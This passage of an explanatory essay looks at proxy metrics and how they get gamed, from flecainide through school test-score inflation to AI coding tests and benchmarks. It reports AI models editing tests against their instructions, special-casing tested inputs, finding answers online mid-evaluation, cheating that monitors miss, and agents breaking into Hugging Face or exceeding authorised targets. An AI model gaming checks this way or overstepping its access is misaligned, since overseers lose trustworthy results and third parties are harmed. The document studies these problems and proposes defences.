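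Nobody gamed the metric in this case. The doctors wanted their patients to live, the measurements were accurate and the surrogate did improve. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had given some warning of the second path by linking flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease. Philosophers of medicine often use the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. The philosopher Holman disputes this and blames the drug industry's influence on the research. The mechanism that doctors relied on was at least incomplete, because it included the drug's effect on extra beats but no other path from the drug to death.

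The size of that other arrow, $d$, may differ between patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying the result to people with other heart conditions, for whom the trial had no data. The drug may be much less dangerous for someone without scar tissue or poor blood supply. Showing this would require a trial that counts deaths in such patients, since a fall in their extra beats would again leave $d$ unknown.

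## Passing tests as a measure of skill and of correct code

Doctors could find out what flecainide did by counting deaths. Schools and software developers can rarely measure their target so directly, because nobody can list everything a pupil knows or run a program on every possible input, so they rely on tests. Test results are downstream metrics, because knowledge helps a pupil pass an exam and correct code passes a well-made test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. But pupils and code can also pass for other reasons.

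### Routes to a pass

Exams and test suites check only a sample of cases. An algebra exam might ask 30 of the thousands of questions the syllabus allows, and a test suite might try a sorting function on a dozen lists. A correct function sorts every list, so it will pass if the tests themselves are right, but a function that passes may fail on every list that wasn't tested.

The table sets out the main routes to a better result, with the condition from the argument for causal proxies that each one violates.

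| Route | School exam | Test suite | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the target | The pupil learns algebra | The programmer corrects the fault | None |
| Knowing the questions | She memorises leaked answers | The code works only for the tested cases | No cheap bypass |
| Knowing the format | She practises the one kind of graph question that comes up every year | The code handles only the kinds of input that the tests usually contain | No cheap bypass |
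| Neglecting what the test leaves out | The school stops teaching geometry | The code works but nobody else can maintain it | Response to the whole target |
| Changing the measurement | A teacher corrects the answer sheets | The programmer edits the tests | No control over the measurement |

Researchers can separate the first route from the others by measuring the same skill with a second test that nobody has a reason to game, a method that comes from research on schools. They can also set a test that only a bypass can pass, a method that comes from research on AI systems that write code.

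### Gains on two tests of the same skill

In the 1990s, several American states began to reward or penalise schools for their pupils' scores on a state exam. The federal government also ran its own test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), in a sample of schools, but no pupil's diploma or teacher's pay depended on it. Better reading should raise scores on both tests, while coaching for the state exam should do little for NAEP scores. If the two tests cover the same skill, the share of a state exam gain that comes from better reading is therefore roughly the NAEP gain divided by the state gain, both in standard deviations.

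In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and its results affected the evaluation of teachers and principals. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. The NAEP gain was about 42 per cent of the TAAS gain for white pupils, who had the smallest TAAS gain, and about 31 per cent for the group with the largest.

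These shares are too low if Texas schools got better at teaching reading skills that NAEP doesn't measure, and too high if the NAEP gains were themselves inflated. In support of the second possibility, Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities, and that more pupils dropped out or repeated a year. Even a genuine gain may not have resulted from the exam. NAEP reading scores rose across the country, and in Texas only white pupils gained more than their national counterparts, by 0.08 standard deviations.

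Results were better in fourth-grade mathematics, where Texan pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain. Their TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998 were much larger. Real learning and score inflation can evidently happen together, as the model with two routes allows.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts Klein and colleagues with another team at RAND, led by David Grissmer, which had celebrated Texas's achievement gains on NAEP. Grissmer's team compared states' NAEP scores after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether gains on TAAS, the state exam, matched gains on NAEP. The two teams' findings do not necessarily conflict, because Texan pupils could have done well for their backgrounds while TAAS still exaggerated their progress.

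Klein and colleagues did not establish what caused the difference, but they considered narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. Texas published the questions after each exam and wrote new ones for the next year, but each new exam looked much like the last. Some schools hired contractors to help teachers and pupils prepare.

They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Among individual pupils, TAAS scores correlated moderately with scores on the other tests, at between 0.42 and 0.53. School averages gave a different result:

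| Correlation between school averages | Range |
|---|---|
| The three other tests with one another | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| TAAS with the three other tests | −0.07 to 0.21 |

One explanation is that pupils in the same school get similar coaching, so the exam still ranks them fairly well against one another, but schools differ in how much they coach, which makes the ranking of schools less accurate. If so, TAAS worked worst for comparing schools, which is what the state used it for. But the sample was small, with 20 schools from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from it.

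### Kentucky's aligned exam

A natural response to coaching is to write an exam worth teaching to. Kentucky tried this with its state test, KIRIS, which relied heavily on tasks other than multiple-choice questions and followed the state's standards for what pupils should learn. Schools received money if their scores improved.

Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, but the state's NAEP reading scores fell slightly over the same period, according to Education Week (2008). Judged by NAEP, none of the gain was genuine. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher who studied the programme, called the state gains "bogus". Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity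 with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Later results were more encouraging. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, though some questioned whether this was only because more pupils with disabilities had missed the test. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state exam and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Critics still doubted that the programme had worked. The Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System* reports that the state's scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly. This is weak evidence about fourth-grade reading, since the ACT tests much older pupils.

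Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) why matching an exam to the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation. Even if every question is worth asking, teachers can neglect material that the exam leaves out but that people assume its scores represent. They can do this only if they can predict what the exam will cover, and matching it too closely to a list of standards makes it more predictable.

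The usual ways of checking a test do not detect this problem. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argue that traditional validation methods are inadequate for gains on high-stakes tests. Checks on a new exam support only the first premise of the argument for causal proxies, because nobody has yet had a reason to look for a bypass.

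### State exams since 2009

State exams still show larger gains than NAEP. reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in reading and mathematics between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the longer gap around the pandemic. State scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations on average and NAEP scores by 0.014. The difference of about 0.05 is smaller than the 0.08 found in two earlier studies, one of 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and one of four states in the 1990s. The difference varied over time and was practically zero between 2011 and 2013.

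reardon and colleagues do not attribute the difference to gaming. It would also arise if state exams match what schools teach more closely than NAEP does, so that real progress shows up more fully on the state exam. NAEP is an imprecise check, too. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, and reardon and colleagues estimate that since 2015 only 38 per cent of the variation in states' NAEP changes has been real, with the rest due to sampling error.

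An inflated score can nevertheless carry a lot of information. Using the estimates for 2015 to 2024, the best prediction of a state's true NAEP change from the change $x$ on its own exam is about

$$-0.008 + 0.22\,(x - 0.041).$$

If a state's exam scores rise by 0.10 standard deviations, its predicted true NAEP gain is therefore only about 0.005, with a typical error of 0.025. Taking the state's figure at face value gives a typical error of 0.087, and even NAEP's own estimate has a typical error of 0.046. Without NAEP as a second test, reardon and colleagues could not know how much to discount the state's scores.

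### Software tests that only a bypass can pass

A second test isn't always necessary for code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered existing programming tasks so that honest work could not pass the tests. They changed the tests to contradict the specification, which describes what the code should do. For example, a specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They told the AI system to follow the specification and leave the tests alone.

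On an ordinary task, a pass could come from correct code or from a bypass, and someone would have to read the code to find out which. Here correct code fails, so the pass rate measures only how often the tests are bypassed.

The tests were changed in two ways. The "one-off" version replaced a single expected answer. An AI system being tested might take the odd answer for a correction to the specification, so a pass on this version could sometimes reflect a misunderstanding. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that contradicted it, so no straightforward function could pass both. An AI system wrote the changes. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, the team checked them by running the original human fix and the unrepaired code, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8 per cent of one-off changes and 3.4 per cent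 of conflicting changes for which either one passed, leaving 349 tasks in each version.

They tested eight models, all from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent, and the eight models averaged 38 per cent. Pass rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks.

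The models bypassed the tests in several ways. Some edited the tests, despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the tested cases or interfered with how the tests compared answers. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

These rates do not measure how often a model cheats on tasks it can solve, because cheating was the only way to pass these tests. But models do cheat on ordinary tasks too. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passing attempts on unaltered benchmarks that an automated monitor had flagged, and most were real cases of cheating.

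Models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more on the impossible ones, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so developers can apparently counteract the tendency. Models also cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because a model has to understand a large program to find a shortcut through it, just as it does to repair it.

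On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with looser instructions to 1 per cent when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for a human reduced it much more, from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The bypasses were just as easy in all these cases, so the ease of a bypass doesn't by itself determine whether an optimiser takes it.

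Cheating can be hard to detect by checking the code afterwards. Zhong and colleagues asked two AI models to look for it, and they caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a monitor missed, the model that wrote the code had contradicted the specification and justified this as keeping compatibility with older versions.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

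The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept. Their judgement covers more of the target than a test suite does, because they also consider whether the new code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for errors. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark runs two groups of tests on each proposed change. The first group failed before the original repair and should now pass. The second group, meant to catch repairs that damage something else, passed before and should still pass.

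METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and showed them 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes without knowing who or what had written each one. METR asked them to judge the changes as they normally would, except that they should not expect new tests.

On average, about 56 per cent of the AI changes passed the automated tests, but the rate at which maintainers would have accepted them was 35 percentage points lower. That means maintainers would have accepted only about 37 per cent of the changes that passed. They also accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, all of which the projects had previously accepted, so METR divided the AI acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the gap was 24 points, and roughly half of the passing changes were still not good enough.

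The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent. That would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some of it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly solve the original problem. The tests don't measure style, so they miss that part of the target. They were meant to detect the other two faults but included too few cases. None of this requires deliberate gaming, because a model can honestly attempt a repair and produce code that happens to work only in the cases tested.

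METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

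If the gap grew as models improved, passing tests would become a worse measure of useful code. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the gap is growing or shrinking, though it gives good evidence that the gap exists.

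### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, rejecting code that does what the specification asks. For example, a test might require an error message to use particular wording that isn't in the specification. Correct code then no longer reliably passes, which violates the condition that the metric responds to the target.

In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which is described in a report in The Decoder and on Epoch AI's September 2026 page about the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks it did not examine. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were faulty now looks too low.

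In METR's own check, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found valid code for only one task. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's finding of faulty tests. A faulty test causes a wrong rejection only when someone submits correct code that the test rejects, and many of the changes METR's maintainers saw may have been wrong. OpenAI also chose tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be most common.

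Faulty tests add noise and change what a high score means. If correct code often fails on 16 per cent of the tasks, a model can score much above 84 per cent only by matching details that the specification doesn't contain. It might do this by luck, or because the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI found that leading models had been exposed to some of the problems in training. Differences between high scores may therefore reflect memorization more than skill.

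A faulty test also accidentally creates a task like Zhong and colleagues' impossible ones. A model trained on such tasks gets no reward for correct code and full reward for bypassing the test. Repairing the tests would therefore improve the measurement and remove some of the incentive to cheat.

### Making tests harder to bypass

The simplest protection is to stop the optimiser from changing the tests. Zhong and colleagues tried this by making the test files read-only and restoring any altered tests before scoring. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, and it didn't reduce the model's ability to solve the original tasks. But the model can still read the tests, so it can still write code that recognises the tested cases. Schools get the same kind of protection when outside staff run an exam, whereas Texan teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils.

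Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating on the impossible tasks further, almost to zero, since it is hard to write code for a case one doesn't know about. But the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, perhaps because tests can clarify what the specification leaves vague. A developer could show the model some tests and score it on others.

Hiding tests protects less against gaming when the tests are predictable, as the TAAS questions were. Hiding tests also doesn't make them measure more of the target. SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the models, but METR's maintainers still rejected much of the code that passed them.

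Generating new tests at random makes them less predictable. If code gives the wrong answer on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ independent random tests is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Code that works only for twelve known lists has a $p$ close to 1 and fails almost immediately. A fault that affects one input in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of going undetected in 1,000 tests, but less than a 0.01 per cent chance in 10,000. A fault that affects one in a million has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests. Random tests are therefore good at catching code written for particular cases, but they often miss rare errors, including any that an attacker has deliberately made rare. They also require a way to find the right answer for each new input, such as an older program that is slow but reliable.

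Schools can do something similar with a large bank of questions. Klein and colleagues recommend computer-based exams that draw on thousands of questions and adapt to each pupil. NAEP already gives each pupil a different sample from a large pool, so the test covers far more of the subject than one pupil could in the time allowed. Using a large pool makes coaching harder and makes the score a better measure of the whole subject.

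Formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. A programmer writes the specification in a mathematical language and supplies a proof that the code satisfies it, and a small program checks each step of the proof. If the checker is sound and the optimiser cannot tamper with it, code that violates the specification cannot pass, so the check cannot be gamed on the part of the target that the specification captures.

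The specification is then the weak point. If it requires only that a sorting function return numbers in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Realistic programs have many such requirements, and an optimiser that is free to write its own specification can leave out the difficult ones. Some requirements, such as the readability that METR's maintainers wanted, are hard to state mathematically.

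Where no test covers the whole target, the remaining option is to use several measures. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, recommends combining multiple measures with professional judgement, and setting targets that schools can reach. A school with an impossible target is in much the same position as a model facing an impossible test. Klein and colleagues suggest using one set of tests for decisions about pupils and another for schools and teachers, and periodically checking gains against an outside test. The outside test stays useful only while nobody has much to gain from raising its scores. If a state paid schools for their NAEP results, it would need another test to check whether those results were genuine.

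## Benchmark scores as a measure of capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Hardly anyone gains from raising NAEP scores, but AI developers use high benchmark scores to attract customers and to decide which training methods to keep. The target is capability, meaning how well a model can do the kind of work the tasks represent. Capability causes scores, so a benchmark score is a downstream metric, like an exam result. But other things also raise it, and the developer or the model controls most of them.

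### What raises a benchmark score

| Cause | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gets better at mathematics | The developer, through training |
| Contamination | The training data include test questions or answers | The developer, though it often happens by accident |
| Training aimed at the task | The model practises multiple-choice questions | The developer |
| The harness (the software around the model) | The software lets the model keep its earlier reasoning | Whoever runs the test, often the developer |
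| Choice of results | The developer tests many versions and publishes the best | The developer |
| Unauthorised access to answers | The model finds the solution online during the test | The model, within limits that the tester sets |

Faulty test suites also change scores, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the score.

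### Contamination and fresh questions

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and people post benchmark questions on the web, so a developer can train on test questions without meaning to. Developers usually try to prevent this by deleting training text that shares a long string of words with a test question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarises research on why this isn't enough. A paraphrased question can get past the filter, and so can a training set derived from the benchmark. Information about the test can leak even when no test question enters the training data. If a developer tries a hundred versions of a model on the same test and keeps whatever raises the score, the model gradually comes to fit that test.

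Some developers now check for more than matching strings when they look for overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders can't do this for most models. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most developers publish no figures on this overlap, and nobody can measure it directly without the training data.

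Outsiders can write new questions, though. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues commissioned about a thousand problems similar in style and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The strongest models of the time lost very little. The same method can be used on current models, but these figures don't apply to them, because developers have since replaced all the models tested.

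A lower score on new questions doesn't prove that a model memorised the old ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, made by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. *What Benchmarks Really Measure* (Salaudeen) reports that ImageNot, a later benchmark with entirely different categories of object, ranks image models in the same order as ImageNet.

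That is reassuring about ImageNet, but Salaudeen cautions against expecting the same of language models. The ImageNet rankings compared methods trained on the same data. People now usually compare finished models, and they know too little about how each was trained to tell whether a better score comes from a better method.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on any of the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of the test. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark results. One direct method, described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), is to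 rank documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and train on roughly the top tenth of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practices as cheating and doubt that anyone could ban them.

The researchers measured the effect on 56 models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematics. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests.

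Memorised answers might still have explained the original gap, so the researchers also varied the format. In a "cloze" test, the model is given the question without a list of options, and the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in points.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal preparation |
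|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column are statistically significant. Memorising the answers should improve a model's scores in both formats, so it is a poor explanation for a lead that appears in only one. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

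Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also draw this as a causal diagram, in which a model's date can affect its score through computing power, through training on the test task, or directly. The extra training is an intervention that makes task preparation equal across models. They estimate that preparation accounts for a difference of 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, while the direct effect is close to zero on both. But the standard error of the direct effect on GSM8K is 3.2 points, so newer models could still have had a real advantage of several points. The estimate also assumes that further practice eventually stops helping, and that every model reached that stage.

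New questions don't solve this problem. Newer models still led by about 1.5 points on both GPQA and MuSR, which some people expected to be free of contamination because access to GPQA is restricted and MuSR was recent. Equal preparation removed the lead on both. It was less effective on MMLU Pro, where it only reduced the gap from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. With MMLU Pro cut to four options, equal preparation reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

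All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but a more recent paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), found a similar pattern in models trained to reason about mathematics. Wang and Heckel prepare each model in two steps. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so this step needs no answer key. In published results, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had outscored the original by 27 points on average. After the original and the specially trained versions received the same preparation, almost none of this lead remained.

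One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger model and kept its lead. Some benchmark gains therefore survive the correction. Both studies cover fairly small models that researchers can download and retrain, and it is unclear how much of the difference between today's largest commercial models would disappear in the same way.

Whether practice of this kind counts as gaming depends on the target. If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, learning how to answer multiple-choice questions raises the score without adding knowledge. GSM8K is a harder case, because a model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics examples may have become better at mathematics, and someone who needs a problem solved won't care how it learned. Giving every model the same further training before the test measures how good each could become with that training. This is useful to a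 company choosing a model to adapt, but less so to one that wants to use a model as it is.

### The harness

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, stores the history and carries out its actions. It matters most on long tasks, where the model needs a record of what it has already tried. A good example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

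OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest messages with a summary, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it is plausible that these two changes caused the increase, since a person who forgot her plan after every move would also do badly at puzzle games.

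In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's next model on two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for all developers' models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and shortening the history. These are some of the scores on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

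| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On these games, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

The 99.9 per cent score is still real, because Astra did complete the games, and people who use it with the same features will benefit from them too. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Both scores measure the model and the harness together.

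Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, as TNW had done in earlier coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but more than a third short of the maximum.

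### Choosing which results to report

A developer with several genuine results can publish the most flattering one. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 per cent.

Luck can also inflate a reported score, as when a pupil reports only the best of ten exam scores. If a developer tests 27 equally capable versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average. The developer could remove this bias by retesting the winning version and publishing only the second score.

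Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions on the site and publish only the scores they liked. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

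Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the top version's lead would have reflected a real difference. But votes also depend on style. If some versions were more flattering or used more formatting, choosing the one with the most votes would partly select for those features, as reward models do.

### Answers that models find during the test

The causes described so far come from decisions people make before or after a test. A model that can run programs and search the web can also find its own bypass during the test.

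*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over a weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, "leapt 20%" to about 64 per cent. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly, so the team suspected that it was bypassing the tasks. The test files turned out to include each project's later history, and the model was looking up the original repair.

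Poolside deleted these records, but closer inspection showed that models were also searching for solutions online. Blocking the web wasn't practical, because many tasks need it. Looking things up is also part of a programmer's job, so a test without the web would measure less of the target. In one case, the model found published code for a similar problem, and Adams and colleagues weren't sure whether to call that cheating. Telling the model not to use existing solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. Adams and colleagues also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, and concluded that evaluators need to examine how a model reached its result as well as the result.

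Evaluators who do catch a model cheating then have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) had this problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on the treatment of cheating:

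| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, completes 6 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on the other 10. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the evaluator discards those 10 tasks. The 30 per cent figure is too low if the model could have completed some of the 10 honestly, and the 80 per cent figure is too high if it couldn't have completed all of them. The 60 per cent figure can be wrong in either direction, because a model may be most likely to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts,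 it had no data left on several important long tasks.

The choice also affects rankings. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks either somewhat below it or far above it. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, which makes long horizons hard to measure even without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. Based instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

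Models may take extreme steps to find a bypass. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

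### What the tasks represent

Even an ungamed score on new questions shows only how well a model did on those questions. People usually want to know about something broader, such as reasoning or medical skill. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure.

Salaudeen distinguishes between claims that need different amounts of evidence. A high score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, is fairly direct evidence that a model will answer new questions on the same subjects correctly. Using the score to predict accuracy in other specialised sciences requires more evidence, and claiming that it measures human-like reasoning requires more still. The last claim depends on how the model gets its answers. A model asked how many legs an animal in a picture has could answer correctly by looking at the picture or by knowing how many legs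 that animal normally has.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. They found common weaknesses in how researchers defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose tasks to represent it and scored the results. A benchmark for "reasoning" that doesn't define the term may not measure any single quality.

In its report on Astra, ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that much of the real world doesn't.

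### When many benchmarks agree

Although each benchmark has these faults, the average of many could still be a good measure of general capability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks have little in common. This suggests that a shared factor influences all the scores, and general capability is an obvious candidate.

In the largest test of this idea, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training every model on the same examples for each benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

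| | Models as they were | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variation in scores explained by one factor | 70% | 86% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76 per cent of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means that they do so for 88 per cent. Even before the extra training, one factor explained most of the variation.

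But correlations can't show what the factor is. Suppose a model's score on benchmark $j$ is

$$M_j = C + P + E_j,$$

where $C$ is capability, $P$ is preparation that helps on every benchmark, and $E_j$ is everything peculiar to benchmark $j$. If these are independent and $E_j$ has the same variance on every benchmark, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

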